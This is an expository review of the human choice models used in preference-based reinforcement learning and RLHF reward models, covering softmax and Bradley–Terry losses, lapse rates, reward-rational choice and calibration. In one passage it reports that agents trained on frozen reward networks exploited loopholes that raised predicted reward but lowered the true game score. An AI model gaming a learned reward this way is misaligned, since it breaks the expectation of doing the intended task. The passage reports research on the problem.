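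Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, did use probabilities, but took them from the normal curve, as Thurstone had. In their model, the expert has a target behaviour in mind and tends to prefer whichever short clip is closer to it, erring mainly when the two are about equally close. They tested the method with simulated experts who answered according to this model. Christiano and colleagues say they closely followed this way of collecting feedback, but they replaced the normal curve with the logistic one without giving a reason.

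A third model was linear. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2013), in *Interactive Robot Education*, named the normal curve and the Luce–Shepard rule as the usual options and rejected both. In their model, the probability of preferring the better run rises linearly with the utility gap between the runs, from one half at a gap of zero to one at a gap of δ. With δ = 2, a gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.75, and the expert never errs at a gap of 2 or more. Akrour and colleagues found this model more convenient than the softmax because they could average over the unknown δ exactly, and because δ is in the same units as utility and so is easier to set. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) kept the linear model.

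Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, list seven loss and likelihood functions from this literature. Christiano and colleagues are the only entry for the logistic curve on its own, so they didn't simply adopt the field's standard practice. They may still have picked up the name "Luce-Shepard" from the field, since *Programming by Feedback*, which they cite as taking the same basic approach, refers to the "Luce-Shepard model" and cites the same works by Luce and Shepard.

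### A one-in-ten chance of a random answer

A grandmaster almost never loses to a beginner. A person labelling hundreds of clips may press the wrong key however different the clips are. Christiano and colleagues write that raters have "a constant probability of making an error", which does not fall to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme. They therefore added a lapse rate of 10%, so that the model becomes

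P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 0.9 × [the softmax probability] + 0.05

The 0.05 is there because a random answer favours each clip half the time. The predicted probability now stays between 5% and 95%, however large the gap.

Suppose twenty people compare a clip in which the agent shoots an enemy ship with one in which an enemy shoots the agent. Nineteen prefer the first, and one presses the wrong key. Under the plain rule, the best-fitting reward gap is ln 19, or about 2.9, and that one mistake would keep it there even if the second clip were a hundred times worse. With the correction, the predicted share preferring the first clip approaches nineteen out of twenty as the gap grows, so the mistake no longer limits the estimate.

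Lowering β would not have the same effect as adding lapses. β would have to fall to 0.29 to give a probability of 95% for a gap of 10, and the probability for a gap of 1 would then be only 57%. The model with lapses gives 71% for a gap of 1, close to the original 73%.

The correction matters most when a label contradicts a confident prediction. The gradient in the table measures how strongly training on one such label changes the predicted gap.

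| Predicted gap in favour of the rejected clip | Plain loss | Loss with lapses | Plain gradient | Gradient with lapses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

At a gap of 10, the plain loss is about 10 and keeps growing with the gap, while the corrected loss is about 3, close to its upper limit of −ln 0.05. Wirth and colleagues describe sigmoid curves as a way to saturate the effect of large differences in utility. The probability of a mistaken choice does level off near zero, but its logarithm keeps falling, so without a lapse rate a single mistake can influence the fit as strongly as the loss allows.

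The older models do no better at this gap. The hinge loss is 11, and a normal curve scaled to follow the logistic one closely gives a loss of about 20. The straight line gives an infinite loss if the gap exceeds δ, because it assigns such a mistake zero probability.

Akrour and colleagues had warned of this danger in 2013. If δ is fixed, they wrote, "one abnormally large mistake" can stop the robot from finding preferences that fit everything else the expert has said, so they let δ vary from one answer to the next. They saw such a mistake in one of five runs of an experiment in which a robot learned to approach another robot. The expert, who was one of the researchers, preferred an attempt in which the robot had spent much less time at the goal. The robot's behaviour got worse, but it recovered after one more answer.

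The lapse rate also makes the network's mistakes harder to correct, because the learner cannot distinguish them from a person's slips. If the network scores the wrong clip 10 units higher, the gradient from a correct label is about 1,200 times smaller than it would be without the lapse rate.

The correction also makes the loss non-convex. A convex function that stays below some ceiling everywhere must be flat, and the corrected loss has a ceiling but is not flat. Suppose a learner has to find a single number, the reward per metre travelled. In one comparison the clips differ by ten metres and the person prefers the longer distance. In three others they differ by one metre and the person prefers the shorter. The plain loss has a single minimum, at a reward of about 0.16 per metre. The corrected loss has its minimum at about 0.17, but a search that starts at −3 keeps moving to more negative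 rewards. This amounts to treating the ten-metre judgement as a slip, and the loss approaches 3.15, compared with 2.53 at the minimum.

Losing convexity would have mattered for APRIL, whose scores are linear, but Christiano and colleagues had already given it up by using a neural network, as Wulfmeier and colleagues had in deep MaxEnt. (Wirth and colleagues say that the network's utility function has a gradient because it is convex, but a gradient requires only differentiability.) The corrected rule is still differentiable and still has only two terms to sum, so Christiano and colleagues could fit human error better without losing any computational advantage they were using.

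The paper cites no source for the 10% and does not estimate it from the contractors' answers. It says that early experiments found the correction helpful, along with other changes such as averaging several reward networks, but it doesn't report those experiments. The usual loss for language-model reward models omits the correction.

### Backflips and Atari games

The main experiments tested whether agents could learn familiar tasks without seeing the reward. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then took three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers also used a synthetic oracle, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward.

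On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons per task were enough to come close to reinforcement learning with the true reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful to just as useful as those of an oracle that answered according to the true reward. But on the task with Ant, a four-legged robot, human answers were clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. Agents trained with 1,400 of the oracle's answers did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward.

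Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, each with 5,500 human comparisons. Agents trained on human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. In Q*bert, where short clips can be hard to follow, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels did better than one trained on the game's score with the same kind of algorithm.

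The researchers then taught behaviours that had no reward function, giving the feedback themselves. The one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300.

These impressive results show that comparisons can teach an agent a task. They measure the agent's success, but not how well the softmax rule predicts people's choices. The researchers had the data to measure that too, because they held out about 37% of the comparisons from each reward network and computed its loss on them. They used this loss only to control overfitting and did not publish it.

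The contractors were also following instructions, not simply reporting their own preferences. For the one-legged robot, they were supposed to compare movement to the right first and use height only to break rough ties. For Ant, standing upright came first and speed was the tiebreaker. Someone who follows such instructions will not trade a little speed for a lot of height, while a sum of rewards generally allows such trades.

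The synthetic experiments also show that the agent's success depends little on the choice rule being right. The agents learned from an oracle that never makes a mistake, even though the model assumes that the oracle answers at random 10% of the time and can make softmax errors the rest of the time.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers changed six things:

- They chose queries at random instead of picking those on which the reward networks disagreed.
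- They trained one reward network instead of several.
- They collected all comparisons at the start.
- They removed one form of regularization, a penalty that limits overfitting.
- On the robotics tasks, they used single frames instead of clips.
- They fitted the network to the true total reward of each clip instead of to comparisons.

None of these tests removed the lapse rate. Removing it would have revealed little about its value with people, because the tests used only synthetic labels, which contain no slips for a lapse rate to explain. The clearest failure came from collecting all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies went on indefinitely. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better than true totals, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. This result supports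 asking for comparisons, whichever curve one fits to them.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) kept the formula and the chess analogy, and examined the learned rewards more directly. In Q*bert, rewards learned from people missed small differences over short periods, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but matched the score well over longer periods. In Montezuma's Revenge, rewards learned from people failed where synthetic labels succeeded. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this partly to labelling errors, to which the game is very sensitive, and partly to people's dislike of seeing the character die, since the game's score does not penalize dying. A choice rule can allow for labelling errors, but the dislike of dying is a real preference rather than an error.

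They also froze reward networks from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In three of the nine games, the new agents did much worse than the originals because they found loopholes that raised the predicted reward but lowered the score. An agent can therefore succeed during training even when its reward network gives badly wrong rewards for behaviour the agent hasn't tried.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found the same problem even when the choice rule was exactly right. They generated preferences from the Bradley–Terry model, using the true reward of a simulated running robot. When they trained the original agent for longer between rounds of comparisons, it performed better, but new agents trained on its reward network performed worse. They suspect that the comparisons came to cover mostly good behaviour, so the network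 learned little about the clumsy movements of an untrained agent.

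## Reward-rational choice and other justifications given after adoption

By 2020, researchers were using the softmax rule to interpret steps through mazes, taxi routes and choices between video clips, and each group had its own reason for it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) turned this practice into a framework in which a robot can treat many kinds of human behaviour, including pressing its off-switch, as softmax choices. The paper also offered a new argument for the rule, thirteen years after engineers had begun using it to infer rewards.

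### One formula for many kinds of feedback

For each kind of feedback, the framework needs a choice set, which contains everything the person could have done, and a grounding function, which maps each option to robot behaviour. The grounding function is needed because a reward function scores behaviour, such as a path across a room, and can't directly score a sentence or a button press. The softmax rule then applies as before, with each option valued by the reward of the behaviour it stands for. If an option could stand for several behaviours, its value is their average reward.

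Suppose a robot can reach the kitchen by crossing a rug or by going around it. Its owner may want to protect the rug, or she may just want the robot to be quick.

| Behaviour | Reward if she is protecting the rug | Reward if she wants speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go around the rug | 2 | 2 |
| Cross the rug | −2 | 3 |
| Stop before the rug | 0 | 0 |

In a comparison, the robot shows her both routes and she picks the one around the rug. At β = 1, the probability of this choice is 0.98 if she is protecting the rug and 0.27 if she wants speed, so her choice multiplies the odds that she is protecting the rug by 3.7.

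Later the robot heads for the rug and she switches it off. She could either do nothing, which stands for the path the robot was about to complete, or press the button, which stands for the path so far followed by standing still. The formula gives a probability of 0.88 that she presses it if she is protecting the rug and 0.05 if she wants speed, so pressing it favours protecting the rug by a factor of about 19. The formula also treats doing nothing as a choice, so if she had not pressed the button, even if she had been looking out of the window, it would have favoured speed by a factor of 8.

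Jeon and colleagues fit the other kinds of feedback into the same scheme:

| Feedback | Choice set | Behaviour each option stands for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | That path |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, smoothly bent by the push |
| Improvement | The robot's path and the person's better version | That path |
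| Instruction | Every instruction that makes sense for the task | A random path that obeys it |
| Hand-written reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | What the robot does in training with that reward |
| Reward or punishment | +1 and −1 | The robot's path for +1, the path the person expected for −1 |
| State of a room | Every state people could have left it in | A random history that ends in that state |

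Considering the options a person didn't choose can make an interpretation of their choice more sensible. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

Some methods had to change to fit the common formula. Earlier work on inferring rewards from the state of a room added up the probabilities of all the histories that could have produced it. Jeon and colleagues instead average the rewards of those histories and then take the exponential. Suppose a tidy hallway has two possible histories, a sensible one with a reward of 2 and an absurd one with a reward of −10. Adding the exponentials gives 7.4, almost all of it from the sensible history. Averaging first gives exp(−4), or about 0.02, so the absurd history makes the tidy hallway look undesirable. In this case, the common formula seems to give a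 worse model than the one it replaced.

### Combining feedback

If each piece of feedback depends only on the reward and not on the other pieces, the learner can multiply their probabilities. Together, the owner's two choices favour protecting the rug by a factor of about 68. A robot could infer one reward function from demonstrations during its training and corrections and shutdowns over its years of use. To add a new kind of feedback, a designer has to specify only the options and what they stand for, and the formula then gives the probability of each choice under a given reward function.

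Reward-rational choice appeals to researchers because it saves them from devising a new model for every signal. This advantage is separate from tractability, differentiability or convexity. The framework doesn't make the calculations easier, and Jeon and colleagues note that the inference is often intractable.

Other researchers took up reward-rational choice. Kaufmann and colleagues follow it in treating almost every type of feedback in their survey as a choice. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses it to describe six types of feedback, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and the off-switch. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) calls it a mathematical theory for combining feedback.

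Yet the probabilities being multiplied don't all have to come from a softmax. *MAVRL* (2026) combines comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, and models each separately. For stops, it uses a geometric distribution over when the person intervenes. The method works with any feedback for which a researcher can write down a likelihood. So the need to combine feedback justifies a probabilistic model of each kind, but the softmax is only the most convenient template.

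The template also requires a β for each kind of feedback, and setting one too high lets that kind outweigh the others. Kaufmann and colleagues report that estimating each β improves learning, but that the known method needs feedback on a task with a known reward, which most tasks lack.

### Options the person never considered

Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot may get the choice set wrong if nobody has written it down. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines this risk. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger pack in dull packaging.

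If her choice set has only one option, she buys it with probability 1 whatever she values, so the purchase is no evidence of her values. A robot that assumes she compared both packs will conclude that she likes flashy packaging. Each further purchase will make the robot more confident, as with the smoker's repeated cigarettes.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in small grids containing lava. The typical mistake did no harm, because the robot's best route stayed the same. They also proved that some mistakes cancel out on average, if the person would give the same feedback from either choice set and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other. The worst losses came when the person's set lacked the best option and only partly overlapped with the set the robot assumed. Her choice could then be the worst option in that assumed set under her true reward, and the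 robot could infer roughly the opposite of what she wanted.

### Experiments with simulated answers

Jeon and colleagues derived the feedback in all three sets of their experiments from a reward they had specified. In a case study, a robot arm had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They started with 1,371 possible weightings of these goals. A hand-written reward, one improved path and one comparison eliminated every weighting that would have produced the wrong behaviour in any of four environments.

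In another experiment, run in grid worlds with fifty different true rewards, the robot chose which kind of feedback to request. Demonstrations were most useful early, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for refining its estimate of the reward. Ibarz and colleagues had already combined the two in that order for Atari games.

Both experiments treated each answer as a hard constraint, as if the person never made a mistake, instead of using the softmax to interpret it. They support combining different kinds of feedback, but they don't test a theory of how people make mistakes.

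Jeon and colleagues did use the softmax in their experiment on what they call meta-choice, a person's choice of which kind of feedback to give. If a person can either correct a robot or switch it off, her decision to switch it off suggests that no correction would have been good enough. The researchers simulated people who chose both the kind of feedback and the feedback itself by softmax. A robot that took the unused kind into account learned more than one that ignored it. But when the simulated people picked the kind of feedback at random and the robot assumed they had picked it deliberately, the robot's choices were considerably worse. These results show that the inference works on data from its own model and can mislead the robot when the choice wasn't deliberate, but they don't show which case real people are closer to.

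### The satisficing argument

Jeon and colleagues introduce the softmax as widespread in psychology, economics and AI, then ask why it is reasonable. For psychology, they cite, among others, the 2009 study by Baker and colleagues, which tested what observers expect of an agent, not how people choose. Six years after Jeon and colleagues' paper, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* cited it for the "standard model of human decision-making". These citations show that the rule is common but add no evidence that it is accurate.

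Their own justification starts from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. They model this as an average reward that falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many patterns of choice have the same average, so they select the one with maximum entropy, which is the softmax. A smaller ε gives a larger β. For the three options worth 2, 1 and 0, a shortfall of 0.42 gives β = 1 and a shortfall of 0.15 gives β = 2.

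They conclude that bounded rationality, "as in satisficing", and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent. The derivation doesn't establish this, because Simon's threshold applies to each choice and theirs applies only to the average. These three people all average 1.5:

| Person | Picks 2 | Picks 1 | Picks 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts anything worth at least 1, with no further preference | 50% | 50% | 0% |
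| Picks the best, but answers at random half the time | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Follows the softmax rule, with β = 0.83 | 62% | 27% | 12% |

The person who satisfices in Simon's sense never takes the worst option, while the softmax chooser takes it about one time in eight.

The argument also does not justify using the same β for different menus. If a person always accepts an average shortfall of 0.42, β is 1 for the menu above but only 0.3 for a menu of two options worth 1 and 0.

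This is therefore only a weak defence of the rule as a description of people. Like Ziebart and colleagues' argument about taxi drivers, it gives a modeller who knows only an average a way to avoid assuming more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention another derivation, in which people spend energy finding out which option is best. That at least gives a possible reason for people's mistakes, although someone would still have to check that the energy spent on thinking has the form the derivation requires.

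Kaufmann and colleagues repeat the satisficing argument in their survey, but the reason they call "particularly compelling" is that the formula has a closed form and therefore an explicit gradient.

### Axioms for an artificial agent

In 2026, Pitis published axioms that lead to the softmax without appealing to ignorance. They address a puzzle about how to value random choice. In standard expected utility theory, a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes. A softmax chooser with β = 1 and options worth 2, 1 and 0 gets 1.58 on average, less than the 2 it would get by always taking the best. Yet maximum causal entropy methods assign this menu a soft value of 2.41.

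Pitis reconciles the two by separating chance, which the world imposes on an agent, from choice, which the agent controls. The argument assumes that:

- the agent's preferences between gambles over fixed plans obey expected utility theory
- its ranking of plans stays consistent as it carries them out
- better actions are more probable, and improving an action never makes the menu worth less
- the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values
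- an action's probability depends only on how much the menu would lose without it

If there are at least three actions, the agent must then choose by softmax and value its menus by the soft formula, for some β. The difference between 2.41 and 1.58 is the extra value the agent places on being able to choose.

The last assumption is the least familiar. Removing the best option lowers the menu's value from 2.41 to 1.31, a loss of 1.09. Under the theorem, the probability of choosing that option is 1 − exp(−1.09), or 0.67, which matches the softmax. Pitis calls the assumption strong, says the result relies heavily on it, and concedes that the axioms don't explain why having a choice is valuable.

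This is a defence of the softmax as a design choice. In practice, the softmax lets engineers add or remove an agent's actions without changing its relative preferences among the others. Even if people violate the axioms, the theorem is still true and the design may still be good. So the theorem can support the softmax as an observation model only if people happen to choose as Pitis thinks an agent should. It also doesn't cover the two-option comparisons used in most RLHF.

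### The case against noisy rationality

In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) write that the model of people as noisy but unbiased "is, of course, wrong". They argue that a model of feedback has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. A novice may judge a robot's performance well but be unable to demonstrate the task. A doctor may check a system's advice more carefully than someone using a phone assistant does. People may also get tired or learn more about the system over time.

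A defender could handle some of this by giving each person, setting or hour its own β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* lets β vary even between comparisons, so that choices likely to reflect a bias count for less. But as long as β can't be negative, lowering it can only make a choice weaker evidence. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that people judging chatbot answers tend to favour assertiveness over factual accuracy. If someone prefers a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, then with a low β their choice still counts as weak evidence for the false answer, when it should not count as evidence for it at all.

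Lindner and El-Assady say researchers use simple models of people mainly because such models make learning more tractable. They list eighteen research questions but don't offer a replacement, and they expect realistic models to make reinforcement learning harder.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming instead that people make good use of limited time and attention. A habit, for example, may be a sensible way to avoid planning the same trip every morning. A learning algorithm built on this assumption can treat some mistakes as more likely than others, and give more weight to a decision that someone has thought about for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that researchers can add known biases to the model one by one, since any list may leave out something important. Learning the biases from behaviour is also difficult, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that many combinations of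 values and biases fit the same behaviour equally well.

Their deeper objection is that a single scale of value may not exist. They describe someone who must choose between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom. She may prefer neither without regarding them as equally good. If she wavers and picks each half the time, the softmax rule assigns them the same value. Changing the noise model would not fix this, because the problem is in the values it takes as input.

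### Useful though false

The usual reply is that every model of people is false, but a simple one shared across tasks can still be useful. Its usefulness depends on how errors in the model affect the inferred reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that when actions are continuous, one can construct, for any set of observations, a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers. The construction changes the person's behaviour at precisely the observed actions, so Hong and colleagues think it unlikely in practice. They also proved that, under a condition called log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average mismatch between the model's choice probabilities and the person's. Roughly,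 the condition means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch. The condition fails in some simple navigation problems.

This is reassuring if a model is nearly right, but it doesn't show that the softmax rule is nearly right. It equally supports building better models, because reducing the mismatch lowers the upper limit on the error.

Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with unlimited data, a learner using the softmax rule finds the right optimal behaviour whatever the exact probabilities of people's choices, as long as people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A model that assumes perfect choice doesn't have this tolerance for error. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) argue in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that a learner can't use the softmax rule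 to infer the correct reward if the rule can't explain people's behaviour when the reward is known. Given Skalse and Abate's result, that is too strong if the learner only needs to know which action is best.

Suppose someone chooses at random among three options 60% of the time and otherwise picks the best, so that she picks the best 60% of the time and each of the others 20%. The softmax rule correctly identifies her favourite, but it also implies that the other two options are equally good, when one may be far worse. The difference matters to a robot that must choose between a certain second-best outcome and a gamble on the best and the worst. Skalse and Abate show that the guarantee doesn't extend to such comparisons unless the only mistake is in β.

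It also does not cover a learner that has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about how actions affect the world. Even with the correct choice rule, a learner may infer a reward that fails when the robot moves to a place where actions have different effects, although engineers had wanted to infer rewards partly so that robots could plan in new situations.

The condition that people take the best action most often also excludes many of the biases that critics worry about. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted person in a grid sees only the nearby reward and walks to it, missing a larger one farther away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one. In the paper's simulations, a person's bias sometimes helped the learner infer the reward when the learner knew which bias it was. Assuming Boltzmann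 rationality for everyone harmed inference much more than the differences between the biases did.

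## Reward models for language models and the data they are fitted to

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI began training language models with the comparison method that Christiano and colleagues had used on simulated robots and Atari games. Labellers compared pieces of text instead of video clips, and the reward model gave each piece a single score. Over the next five years, researchers changed the labellers' task several times but barely changed the formula for interpreting their answers. The main change was that they dropped the 10% chance of a random answer, without giving a reason in their papers.

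### From four options to two

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labellers a passage with four continuations or summaries from a language model and asked which was best. They used four options so that labellers would get more out of the time they spent reading the passage. They asked for a choice instead of a score because people in early experiments had struggled to give consistent scores. Their loss for one choice is

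loss = −ln [exp(r(x, chosen)) / sum over the four options y of exp(r(x, y))]

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. (The published formula omits the minus sign.) This is the softmax rule with β set to 1 and no lapse rate.

With four options, the independence of irrelevant alternatives matters again, because all four come from the same model and may be near-duplicates. Suppose four summaries are equally good, but three are paraphrases of each other and the fourth makes a different point. If labellers first choose between the two points and then pick a paraphrase at random, the distinct summary gets half the votes and each paraphrase gets a sixth. The best-fitting reward for the distinct summary is then ln 3 (about 1.1) higher than for each paraphrase, even though it is no better. If the same labellers had compared two summaries at a time, they would have shown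 no preference.

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to pairs, which avoids this problem. Their loss is

loss = −ln σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

where σ is the logistic function. They describe the score as the log odds that labellers will judge a summary to be the better one. They credit the approach to "learning to rank", a field that trains search engines to order their results, and cite the 2017 work on simulated environments only as related research. Christiano co-wrote both papers, so this citation probably says little about where the formula came from.

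Labellers also recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the loss uses only which summary they preferred, so a certain preference and a marginal one provide the same training signal.

### Rankings and margins

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. To collect comparisons faster, its researchers asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, then split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The loss for a prompt is the 2020 loss averaged over these pairs, again without a lapse rate or an explicit β.

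Pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs for a prompt at once, which also saved computation because the network scored each answer only once.

The formula still treats the pairs as independent choices. For three answers worth 2, 1 and 0, it gives a probability of about 13% to cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so asking for rankings hides any that labellers would have produced by judging the pairs separately.

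The Plackett–Luce model is a proper softmax model of rankings. In it, a person picks the best answer from the whole list by softmax, then the best of those remaining, and so on. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes it as the generalization of Bradley–Terry to rankings. The model gives the correct ranking of the three answers a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49. With at most nine answers to rank, such probabilities would have been easy to compute.

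DeepMind's version, for its chatbot Sparrow, let raters reject every option. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes a loss that treats a rejection as the choice of a "phantom" option with a score of 0. The formula gives rejection a probability of 0.16 if two answers each score 1, and 0.58 if each scores −1. Rejections therefore indicate whether the answers are good or bad, which ordinary comparisons cannot do because they show only which answer is better.

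Meta used the strength of labellers' preferences when it trained *Llama 2* (2023). It subtracted a margin, m, from the difference in scores:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) − m)

The researchers tried one set of margins that ran from 0 for the weakest preferences to 1 for the strongest, and another that ran from 0 to 3. With a margin of m = 3, the preferred answer's reward must exceed the other's by 4 to get the loss that a difference of 1 would give without a margin. As in max-margin planning, the learner has to separate the options by more than the choice alone requires.

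With a margin added, the formula no longer gives the probability of a choice. If two answers have equal scores and m = 1, it assigns 0.27 to each being preferred, and these add up to 0.54 rather than 1. The margin improved accuracy on pairs that were easy to tell apart, and the larger margin improved it more. It also pushed scores towards two extremes. *UltraFeedback* (2023) used the same loss with margins taken from numerical ratings, and set the margin to zero for datasets that had only rankings.

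Meta then removed the margin for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) because it helped less as the data grew, which left the 2020 formula. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) also used the standard Bradley–Terry loss, after experimenting with a hinge loss and other ways of enlarging the margin. It describes the losses of InstructGPT and Anthropic's 2022 assistant as Bradley–Terry losses too. These teams adjusted the loss to improve performance, and did not present their alternatives as theories of how labellers choose.

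### Why β could go and what replaced the lapse rate

These formulas can all omit β because choices determine only the product of β and the reward scale. If people choose with β = 2, a learner that fixes β at 1 will infer rewards twice as large as the true ones.

The papers use β for the strength of a penalty that discourages the language model from moving too far from its starting point, which I call κ here to avoid confusion. Ziegler and colleagues state that training with this penalty would ideally make the probability of each answer proportional to its original probability times exp(r/κ). This is also a softmax, but it describes the language model's behaviour, not people's.

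The scale of the rewards matters at this stage. Stiennon and colleagues set κ to 0.05 in their main runs. If labellers prefer one summary to another 73% of the time, the reward gap is 1, and the ideal trained model multiplies the odds of producing the preferred summary rather than the other by exp(20), or about 485 million. If the researchers had fixed β at 2, the gap would have been 0.5 and the factor about 22,000. In practice, training stops well short of the ideal, but engineers still have to choose κ to suit the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues, like Christiano and colleagues, rescaled their rewards to a fixed variance. In the 2020 and 2022 papers, the rewards were only shifted so that a reference set averaged zero.

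Rescaling the rewards cannot account for the lapse rate in this way, because it cannot turn a curve that levels off at 95% into one that approaches 100%. The lapse rate may have mattered less for text, because most gaps in reward were small, and at small gaps a 10% lapse rate barely changes the predicted probability. Researchers also trained for a single pass through the data, which limits how far one mistaken label can move the scores.

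Stiennon and colleagues put more effort into reducing labellers' errors than into modelling them. They trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback and dismissed the worst performers. They tried leaving out labellers who often disagreed with the researchers, but this did not improve the reward model. Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but keeping them was better than discarding them.

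### What 73% agreement means

Several papers report how often people made the same choice. Random guessing would produce 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two.

| Study | Who made the choices | Options | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two researchers | 4 | About 60% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | A researcher and a labeller, judging sentiment | 4 | 38% |
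| Ziegler and colleagues | A researcher and a labeller, judging summaries | 4 | 46% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 2 | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | A researcher and a labeller | 2 | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two labellers | 2 | 72% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Two labellers who supplied training data | 2 | 72.6% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Two labellers who did not | 2 | 77.3% |

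Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person picks the better answer 73% of the time when the reward gap is only 1. Treating the rate at which two people agree as the rate at which each picks the better answer understates the gap, because either of them may be wrong. If each independently picks the better answer with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For 73% agreement, p is 0.84 and the gap is about 1.65, which is still small.

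Two labellers would also agree 73% of the time if 46% of pairs were obvious and the rest were coin tosses. A perfect reward model would then match a single label only 73% of the time, compared with 84% if every pair had the same gap. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement would rise to about 78% if every pair had the same gap, and would not rise if the pairs were a mixture of obvious ones and coin tosses. Many pairs therefore seem to have had a better option that labellers sometimes missed.

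Errors were also more common on harder pairs. Researchers agreed about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries sampled from the same model, and about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with one written by a person. This is evidence for noise that falls as the gap between the summaries grows, rather than a lapse rate alone, but it does not favour the logistic curve over other increasing curves.

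With gaps this small, the choice of curve makes little difference. A normal curve that matches the logistic one at a gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.845 at a gap of 1.65, while the logistic gives 0.839. Telling the two curves apart would take roughly 13,000 judgements of pairs known to have exactly that gap.

Reward models agree with labellers about as often as labellers agree with each other. InstructGPT's researchers divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of preferences in the training groups and 69.6% in the group left out. *RAFT* (2023) reports accuracies of 75.8% for a reward model with 3 billion parameters and 81.7% for one with 13 billion, on Anthropic's public data. But accuracy cannot test the choice rule, because any rule that makes the higher-scoring answer more likely to be chosen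 would predict the same preferences from the same scores.

### Calibration

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tested whether the size of the gap between two answers' scores, as well as its direction, matched people's preferences. Researchers grouped pairs of answers by score gap and measured how often people had preferred the higher-scoring answer. If the scores are calibrated and the logistic rule holds, people should prefer it 73% of the time at a gap of 1, 88% at a gap of 2 and 95% at a gap of 3.

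Reward models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness were very well calibrated. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident: people preferred the higher-scoring answer more often than the models predicted. These results are better evidence of fit than anything in the 2017 robotics and Atari experiments. They also suggest that leaving out the lapse rate did not worsen the fit much, since unmodelled lapses would tend to make a model overconfident at large score gaps.

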